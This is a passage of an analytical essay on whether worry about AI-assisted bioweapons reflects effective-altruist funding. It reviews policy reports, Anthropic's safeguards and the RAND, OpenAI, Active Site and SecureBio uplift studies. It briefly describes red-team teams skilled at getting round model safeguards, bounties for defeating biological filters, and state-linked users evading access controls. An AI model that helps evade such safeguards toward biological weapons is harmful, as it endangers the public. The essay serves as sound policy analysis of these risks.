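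The committee expected its findings to become outdated, so it recommended an "if-then" strategy, under which particular advances would prompt a new assessment. One was a model that could "predictably generate a novel replication-competent virus", meaning one able to copy itself. Whether the Stanford result counts as "predictably" is debatable, but it comes close enough that a new assessment seems due under the Academies' own criteria. This is probably the defenders' best evidence, because a committee without EA funding set the condition before anyone knew the result.

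The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology is less useful to them. Congress created it, and its 2025 final report was mostly about competition with China. Hopkins notes in *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* that the commission wanted the government to treat biological data as a strategic resource and complained that China uses open American data while closing off its own. The office of its chair, Senator Todd Young, had hosted a Horizon fellow, but that is a weak connection to a report with such different priorities.

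The International AI Safety Report 2026, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired with advisers from about thirty countries, noted that several companies added safeguards in 2025 because they couldn't rule out that their models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. It also said it was hard to tell how far practical obstacles still hold novices back. The British government supported the work, though Bengio's research nonprofit, LawZero, has received money from Open Philanthropy. A more serious limit on the report's independence is that its statement about novices relies on the companies' judgement of their own models.

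### The Trump administration's AI Action Plan

The Trump administration had revoked Biden's order and had political reasons to drop the subject. Yet its AI Action Plan of July 2025 warned that the most powerful systems might pose "novel national security risks in the near future", a line that Bullock (2025) praised in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*. The plan called for an enforced requirement that federally funded research institutions buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and verify customers. It also asked the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to test advanced models for national security risks. If the concern had existed only because EA grantees had access to Biden's White House, it should have faded when they lost that access.

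Dean Ball, then a White House adviser, told Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan* that he "held the pen" for most of the process, and that whoever does so decides between agencies when their comments conflict. MeriTalk reported that he left in August 2025 for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank where he had worked before. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that came out of the EA movement, he called himself "a regulation sceptic and techno-optimist". Ball talks to effective altruists, but he is unlikely to have written the concern about bioweapons into the plan on their behalf.

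Groups with EA funding openly lobbied for the biosecurity provisions. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) had asked the administration to develop tests of AI models for biosecurity vulnerabilities and to keep the federal framework for DNA screening. The centre noted with satisfaction that several provisions matched its main recommendations. NTI had also asked for strong screening. MacKenzie, in *White House Releases AI Action Plan*, says the plan adopted proposals from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, including investment in biosecurity. The White House therefore may not have reached the concern independently, but the plan shows that officials with strong incentives to reject this advice either found it persuasive or already agreed with it.

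Many in the Trump administration also had a reason to worry about biology that was unrelated to chatbots, because they believe that COVID-19 escaped from a laboratory. In May 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which targets "gain-of-function" research that makes pathogens more dangerous. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) describes the two policies that followed. The first, from July 2026, restricts certain experiments but exempts purely computational research unless it involves an entity of concern, such as a hostile country. The second, from 5 November 2026, requires recipients of federal life-science money to use certified DNA suppliers. It places the duties on suppliers and their customers, not necessarily on the developers of AI models.

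The Action Plan also encouraged open-weight AI. This complicates the case made by critics such as Casado, because the White House accepted a version of the fear without using it to argue against open models.

Executive Order 14292 set an August 2025 deadline for new screening rules, but the administration missed it by fifteen months. As Transformer noted in February 2026, American law did not then require anyone to screen DNA orders. The administration had also cut the Department of Health and Human Services' workforce by nearly a quarter. Officials evidently thought the risk justified a policy, but they didn't act as if they expected an attack soon.

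### The 2026 survey of national security experts

In September 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology, a Washington think tank, published a survey of more than 100 national security experts. Bettelheim and Owens reported that 70% of them believed AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a bioweapon, or will within two to three years.

The 70% figure in *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) comes from an optional section on chemical and biological weapons, which only 25 of the 111 respondents took. It therefore represents about 17 people. Of those who answered the question, 33% thought AI already raised the risk meaningfully, 37% expected it to do so within two to three years, and 12% thought it unlikely ever to happen. In that section, 52% also expected AI to help attackers more than defenders. Most of the 25 were specialists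 in weapons of mass destruction, so their opinions are worth more than those of 25 random officials, but a few different volunteers could have changed the figure substantially.

The survey's sampling is a bigger problem than its size. The think tank sent 350 invitations through professional networks, asked participants to suggest others, and offered $150 for a completed survey. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that this probably attracted people who already consider AI an important policy issue. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, sponsored the project, and two of the four authors work at the Forecasting Research Institute, an Open Philanthropy grantee. The think tank says its supporters do not determine its conclusions, and the report describes its methods openly. But with this sponsor and sample, the survey is weak evidence that the concern is independent of advocacy.

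The written answers are more informative than the percentages. Respondents broadly accepted that AI can design pathogens but disagreed about how much that matters. One called custom pathogens "neat and exciting and scary" but far less important than the ability to grow, store and spread them. Some worried mainly about small groups, others about states. Experts who had just taken their views from a campaign would probably have given more similar answers.

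### Anthropic's warnings and its safeguards

Of the prominent groups that hold the concern, Anthropic is the least independent. Besides its ties to Moskovitz and Open Philanthropy, it sells the kind of product it warns about. In July 2023 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a Senate subcommittee that chatbots could already supply, incompletely and unreliably, some of the knowledge for making biological weapons that people can't find through Google or in textbooks. Extrapolating two to three years ahead, he saw a "substantial risk" that models would fill in all the missing pieces and enable many more people to carry out large-scale attacks. Anthropic had studied the question with biosecurity experts for six months but did not publish its data, so senators could not check his claims against it.

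Others were making similar forecasts, but not all of them were independent of the EA community. Sella Nevo of RAND told VentureBeat that AI models could plausibly matter a great deal to national security within two years, and gave misuse for biological weapons as an example. The reporter found that he too had close ties to the community.

Safeguards cost a company more than testimony does. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under what it calls AI Safety Level 3, with tighter security for the model's weights and filters that block help with weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model was dangerous enough to require these protections, but said it could no longer rule this out, as it had for earlier models. When it released Opus 4.6 with the same level of protection in February 2026, the company admitted that it did not know how its test results translated into real-world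 uplift, the extra help a model gives someone over the internet alone.

Bettelheim and Owens report that Anthropic's newest models restrict biological queries that people could misuse. Those restrictions also affect some scientists with legitimate work and research budgets, and a competitor is free to serve them. A company that exaggerated the danger only to make its product sound powerful would have little reason to turn them away.

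The commercial motive is more plausible for Anthropic's policy proposals. According to the Congressional Research Service, the company published a framework in June 2026 proposing that governments require developers of the most advanced models to test for catastrophic risks, including biological weapons, and answer to a public agency. Anthropic already runs such tests, so such a law would cost it less than a newcomer. Amodei may sincerely believe in the danger and also welcome rules that suit his company. Outsiders can't separate the two motives, so there is good reason to rely on evidence the company didn't produce.

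Anthropic's competitors have shown similar concern. In December 2025, Transformer reported, OpenAI described GPT-5.2 as "on the cusp" of helping novices cause severe biological harm. OpenAI has since offered up to $50,000 to people who can defeat its biological safeguards. Chivers (2026), in *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism*, reports a Google DeepMind researcher's warning that information used to make a vaccine can also help create a weapon. EA money is a poor explanation for a concern that has spread to Google. But that spread doesn't rule out self-interest, because all three companies sell closed models.

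In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that, between December 2025 and August 2026, it had cut off users in five cases where their use of Claude could have supported biological weapons development. In two of them, researchers wanted help with gain-of-function work on dangerous viruses. Anthropic wrote that the cases were evidence "not of the imminence of biological threats" from Claude's help, but of research linked to "state actors of concern" who routinely got around its access controls. The Congressional Research Service adds that Anthropic called the users "working scientists" and did not assert that they meant harm. Unlike the untrained attackers Amodei had described to the Senate, they already had laboratories and expertise. Most of the biosecurity specialists Transformer interviewed worried more about such people than about novices.

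The period Amodei had specified ended in July 2026 with no publicly known large-scale attack that used AI. He had forecast a risk, not an attack, so this doesn't refute him. He was roughly right about when leading companies would lose confidence that their models were harmless in a novice's hands. But he had warned that models might supply *all* the missing pieces, and a company's inability to rule out serious help is much weaker evidence of that than a demonstration would be. In an early 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he still argued that if enough malicious people had an easy way to kill millions, one of them would eventually use it.

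## What the experiments found, and who paid for them

In his forecast, Dario Amodei assumes that a lack of information stops most would-be attackers. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Kathleen Vogel, who study past weapons programmes, think other obstacles matter more. One is tacit knowledge, the skill people learn by practice and from each other and find hard to write down. Another is organisation, because building a weapon takes specialists who can work together for years.

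### Whether anyone can learn laboratory work from a text

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's main evidence, in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), comes from the Soviet Union. Officials gave a new plant in Kazakhstan the documents for an anthrax weapon that colleagues elsewhere had already developed. The plant still needed several years, and experienced people from the older sites, before it could produce the weapon. Vogel's best-known case is a virus that scientists in New York State built from its published genetic sequence in 2002, which alarmed people who thought anyone might now do the same. In *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013), she argued that the team had relied on hands-on skills built up over years in one laboratory, and that other scientists struggled to reproduce a crucial step from written instructions. But both cases concern written documents, and a chatbot can also answer follow-up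 questions.

Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey of RAND replied in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025) that people can put much of this supposedly tacit knowledge into words. Their main historical case is Anders Breivik, the Norwegian extremist who taught himself to make explosives and bombed Oslo in 2011. They also asked three chatbots to explain work similar to what Vogel had studied, and judged the guidance accurate. The Breivik comparison is weak because making a bomb doesn't require keeping organisms alive. The chatbot test is better evidence that a model can write down the instructions, but no novice tried to follow them.

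Both sides can cite Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that failed with biological weapons in the 1990s despite having money and trained scientists. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, a RAND report from January 2024, Mouton, Lucas and Guest attribute the failure to poor understanding of the bacterium. If they are right, the cult lacked knowledge that a chatbot might supply. They also counted only 36 terrorist attacks with biological weapons in fifty years, though the low number could reflect a lack of interest as much as a lack of skill.

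SecureBio, the biosecurity nonprofit with ties to the MIT class exercise, has tried to divide tacit knowledge into separate skills. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) rank these skills by how long a beginner needs to learn them. They estimate that learning to handle basic equipment takes days with a supervisor or weeks without one, while learning to diagnose a failure that nobody has documented takes years. They think the simplest route to misuse requires only the skills that are quick to learn. These are experienced scientists' judgements rather than measurements, and checking them would require putting beginners in a laboratory.

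### RAND's attack plans

In the first controlled study, in the summer of 2023, Mouton and colleagues asked twelve teams of three, with members from RAND and the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, to plan biological attacks, only on paper, in four scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and the other two also had an LLM, a different one for each team. The teams had seven weeks, and each member could spend up to 80 hours. Eight experts scored the plans from 1 to 9 for biological and operational feasibility, and the researchers combined these scores into a single score for viability.

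Teams using one model scored an average of 0.12 points higher than the internet-only teams (p = 0.87), and teams using the other scored 0.56 points lower (p = 0.25). A p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the model made no difference. Both values are above 0.05, the usual cutoff for statistical significance. No plan scored high enough to count as satisfactory.

Who was on a team mattered more than whether it had an LLM. RAND added three teams to one scenario, all with an LLM. Two of them knew little about biology or LLMs, and they produced two of the three worst plans in the exercise. The third was skilled at getting round safeguards and produced the best plan, but it relied mainly on scientific papers. The judges also scored that plan without the final discussion that had lowered the other scores by more than half a point on average. A reduction of that size would have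 moved the team out of first place.

Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning an attack was beyond the capabilities of the models of 2023, which is a stronger claim than their data support. With so few teams, they could detect only a difference of about one point or more, so they could easily have missed a modest benefit. One of the models also refused many questions, which makes it hard to tell whether it lacked the knowledge or withheld it. The researchers were more careful elsewhere in the report, writing that their results "could not disprove the existence of risk".

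### OpenAI's study and the correction Marcus disputed

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), published days later, describes a test with 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students. Half of each group could use GPT-4 as well as the internet. Gryphon Scientific wrote five research tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat, and its experts graded the answers without knowing who had used the model.

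On a ten-point scale, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy and 0.82 points higher for completeness than experts without it. For students, the differences were 0.25 and 0.41. But the experts used a version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students used the public one. The experts' larger gains may have come from their version of the model rather than their training.

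OpenAI described the gains as mild and not statistically significant. The lack of significance depends on a correction for multiple comparisons. Suppose researchers test accuracy on five tasks in two groups, which makes ten tests. If the tests are independent and each has a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. The Bonferroni correction, which OpenAI used, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With ten tests, the threshold falls from 0.05 to 0.005, so a difference with a p-value of 0.02 no longer counts as significant. OpenAI may have run more than ten tests. In a footnote, it acknowledged that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if total accuracy had been the only thing tested.

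Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, thought that footnote revealed a mistake in OpenAI's analysis. He argued that the correction is meant to stop researchers from searching many unplanned comparisons for one that looks significant by chance. In his view, OpenAI had an obvious question from the start, whether an LLM makes people more accurate, and a single test of total accuracy would answer it. He guessed that the mistake was innocent, but said it led the company to underreport a risk. He also pointed out that a null result can't prove there is no effect, especially with only 25 people in each condition.

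Marcus is right about the main test. OpenAI wrote that missing a real danger could do far more harm than raising a false alarm, which is a reason not to use such a strict threshold. Some of his other arithmetic is weaker. He compared the experts' gains on all five tasks to five coins all landing tails, a 1-in-32 chance, but the same people did all five tasks, so the results weren't independent. He also stressed a task in which four of 25 experts with GPT-4 reached a high score, against one of 25 without it. If the model made no difference, chance would put at least four of those five people in the GPT-4 group about 17% of the time. Even if it were statistically significant, a gain of 0.88 points on a written answer may be too small to matter to an attacker, and nobody has established how large a gain would matter.

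People on both sides have drawn support from the RAND and OpenAI studies. *GPT-4 Biothreat Risk is Low*, a news item on OpenAI's study, reported "negligible additional risk", but the study was too small to establish that. Some effective altruists also circulated RAND's null result, one of them because they had earlier shared more alarming claims. Those who worry about the risk point to the experts' gains and to how quickly models improve. OpenAI's study also gave sceptics an argument that doesn't depend on statistics. Its researchers were surprised by how much dangerous information was already online, and concluded that laboratory access and expertise were more likely to be the bottleneck, a view close to that of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Vogel.

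Both studies are out of date because they tested models from 2023. Fortune (2025) reported that in June 2025 OpenAI expected some successors of its o3 model to reach the company's high-risk category for biological weapons. NTI's *Risky Business* reports that OpenAI later classed ChatGPT Agent as having "High capability" in biology.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

By then models were also scoring very well on written tests. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. A METR researcher helped lead a trial to find out whether such scores carried over to laboratory work.

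*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that trial, which the research group Active Site ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts. It randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The companies' filters for dangerous requests were off. Over eight weeks, participants attempted five tasks with harmless materials that together stood in for the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them how to do the tasks, and the staff who assessed their samples didn't know which participants had access to the models.

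Four of the 77 novices with LLMs completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). Specialists and forecasters with strong track records had expected 27% with LLMs and 12% without, so they overestimated both groups' success rates and the benefit of the models.

So few people finished that the main comparison is weak evidence either way. If LLMs had doubled the odds of finishing, a trial with these completion rates would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. Hong and colleagues therefore pooled all five tasks in an analysis they devised after the trial. They estimated that LLMs made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are compatible with a slight hindrance or with more than a doubling, though some benefit is likelier than none. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular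 biology?* describes the result as a positive trend that was not statistically significant. The LLM group did best at growing human cells, where 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group.

The internet-only group's 55.3% success rate in cell culture matters to the argument about tacit knowledge, because researchers had expected the task to be difficult without a mentor. It supports Jia and colleagues on how quickly beginners pick up basic skills. Yet very few people completed the whole sequence, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single LLM, perhaps because watching someone work teaches things that text does not. Vogel sat on the trial's advisory board, so the researchers had consulted at least one prominent sceptic about the design.

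Nine months later, researchers from SecureBio and RAND reviewed the participants' chat logs and notebooks. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined a step that participants could do entirely on a computer, choosing which pieces of DNA to use. The original analysis counted 56 people in the LLM group as having requested the right ones. Many had also requested wrong ones, and only 29 went on to use the right pieces with the right method. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, which is 41%, compared with 21% if all 56 are counted. Bad advice from the models, and not just inexperience in the lab, apparently held many of the others back.

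Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, so a new trial might find a larger benefit. Their reanalysis cannot replace such a trial, because nobody tested a newer model in the laboratory. Participants with better advice might still have failed at the lab work.

Even a large benefit in the laboratory might not raise the danger proportionally. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters said that if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold benefit, they would associate it with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Their estimates of biological risk converged noticeably after they saw the actual results and each other's forecasts.

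Some effective altruists think novices are the wrong people to study. Experts are closer to being able to make a weapon, so less help could be enough for them. Active Site's trial did not test that possibility, and OpenAI's results are weak evidence for it.

### Why the computer-based study found so much more

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues), also from February 2026, reported a far larger effect. Researchers at SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing AI, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, allowing up to 13 hours for some of them. Participants with LLMs got about 17% of answers right, compared with 5% for those with only the internet. The LLM group also beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had taken.

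Novices with LLMs got roughly three and a half times as many answers right as those without, but still got most of them wrong. The 4.16-fold gain in accuracy reported in the headline is actually an odds ratio, which compares the two groups' ratios of right answers to wrong ones. About 90% of the novices with LLMs reported no difficulty with the models' safeguards, which is a more direct cause for concern.

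This result and Active Site's can both be right. Zhang and colleagues counted a correct answer as success, and a model could often supply one without much help. Models working alone frequently scored higher than the novices using them. In Active Site's laboratory, participants had to turn advice into living cells and usable DNA over many steps, and an early mistake could ruin all the later ones. They also had to recognise bad advice, which is hard for a beginner. Some participants in the computer study had experience testing or prompting language models, while 40% of Active Site's LLM group never uploaded an image to a model.

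In one of the computer tests, everyone received the key scientific paper in advance, and the LLM group did no better than the control group. This may mean that the models had mostly been helping people find the right information, but it is only a hint, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and the models refused some requests.

Zhang and colleagues went further than their evidence when they suggested that LLMs may be lowering the barrier of "tacit technical knowledge". None of their participants used laboratory equipment, and the researchers acknowledged that the effect on physical work was still an urgent open question.

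Both studies tested mid-2025 models, which companies have since replaced. The results are a poor guide to what a novice could do with the models of late 2026, and are more likely to understate how much those models would help than overstate it.

### Whether the funders got the answer they wanted

Open Philanthropy reportedly funded a paper by the biosecurity researcher Michael Montague, who doubted that AI adds much to the biological threat. If Open Philanthropy's money had bought alarming conclusions, the studies it paid for should lean towards alarm, and this one doesn't. The table lists this paper alongside the experiments, including the two early MIT exercises that had no suitable control group.

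| Study | Funder | Finding | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soice and colleagues | None named | Chatbots gave students information relevant to causing a pandemic | More concern |
| Gopal and colleagues | Open Philanthropy | An open model helped once its safeguards were gone | More concern |
| Montague | Reportedly Open Philanthropy | AI adds little to the threat | Less concern |
| Mouton and colleagues | Unnamed RAND donors and RAND's own income | No significant difference in attack plans | Less concern |
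| OpenAI | OpenAI's own study | Small gains, not significant after correction | Mixed |
| Hong and colleagues | Frontier Model Forum, Sentinel Bio, Packard Foundation | No significant difference in completion | Less concern |
| Zhang and colleagues | None named | Large gains on computer tasks | More concern |

RAND's study is a problem for the view that funders bought the results, because Open Philanthropy may well have helped to pay for it, and it produced one of the null results that sceptics cite most. The report lists its funding as "gifts from RAND supporters and income from operations" and doesn't name the supporters. But Open Philanthropy had given RAND several large gifts in 2023, and Jeff Alstott, whose centre worked on these subjects, oversaw the research.

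Active Site's funding is harder to classify. The Frontier Model Forum represents leading AI companies. Sentinel Bio makes biosecurity grants, so a full account of the money would have to include its own donors. Both had representatives on the advisory board that authorised publication, so they could have objected to a disappointing result, but it was published. It is also unclear whether AI companies would have preferred an alarming result, since a reassuring one protects sales.

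The direction of the findings is more closely associated with SecureBio's involvement than with any funder. SecureBio staff, or its co-founder Kevin Esvelt, worked on all three studies that point towards more concern. Open Philanthropy has funded SecureBio, so its money could have affected the findings indirectly. Alternatively, people who already expected danger may have designed tests that were likely to reveal it. But SecureBio staff also helped design and run Active Site's trial, which didn't produce the result a campaigner would have wanted.

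Null results can't rule out a bias in which questions get funded. All the experiments in the table test how much an LLM might help an attacker. None tests how much the same model would help people who detect outbreaks or develop vaccines, or compares limits on AI with screening of synthetic DNA orders. A null result for one generation of models also naturally leads researchers to propose testing the next. Mouton and colleagues wanted larger exercises with more models, and OpenAI saw a "clear and urgent need for more work". Researchers could report every result honestly and still keep Washington's attention on the question their funders had chosen.

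Unpublished studies are missing from the table as well. The best-known is the Anthropic investigation behind Amodei's Senate testimony.
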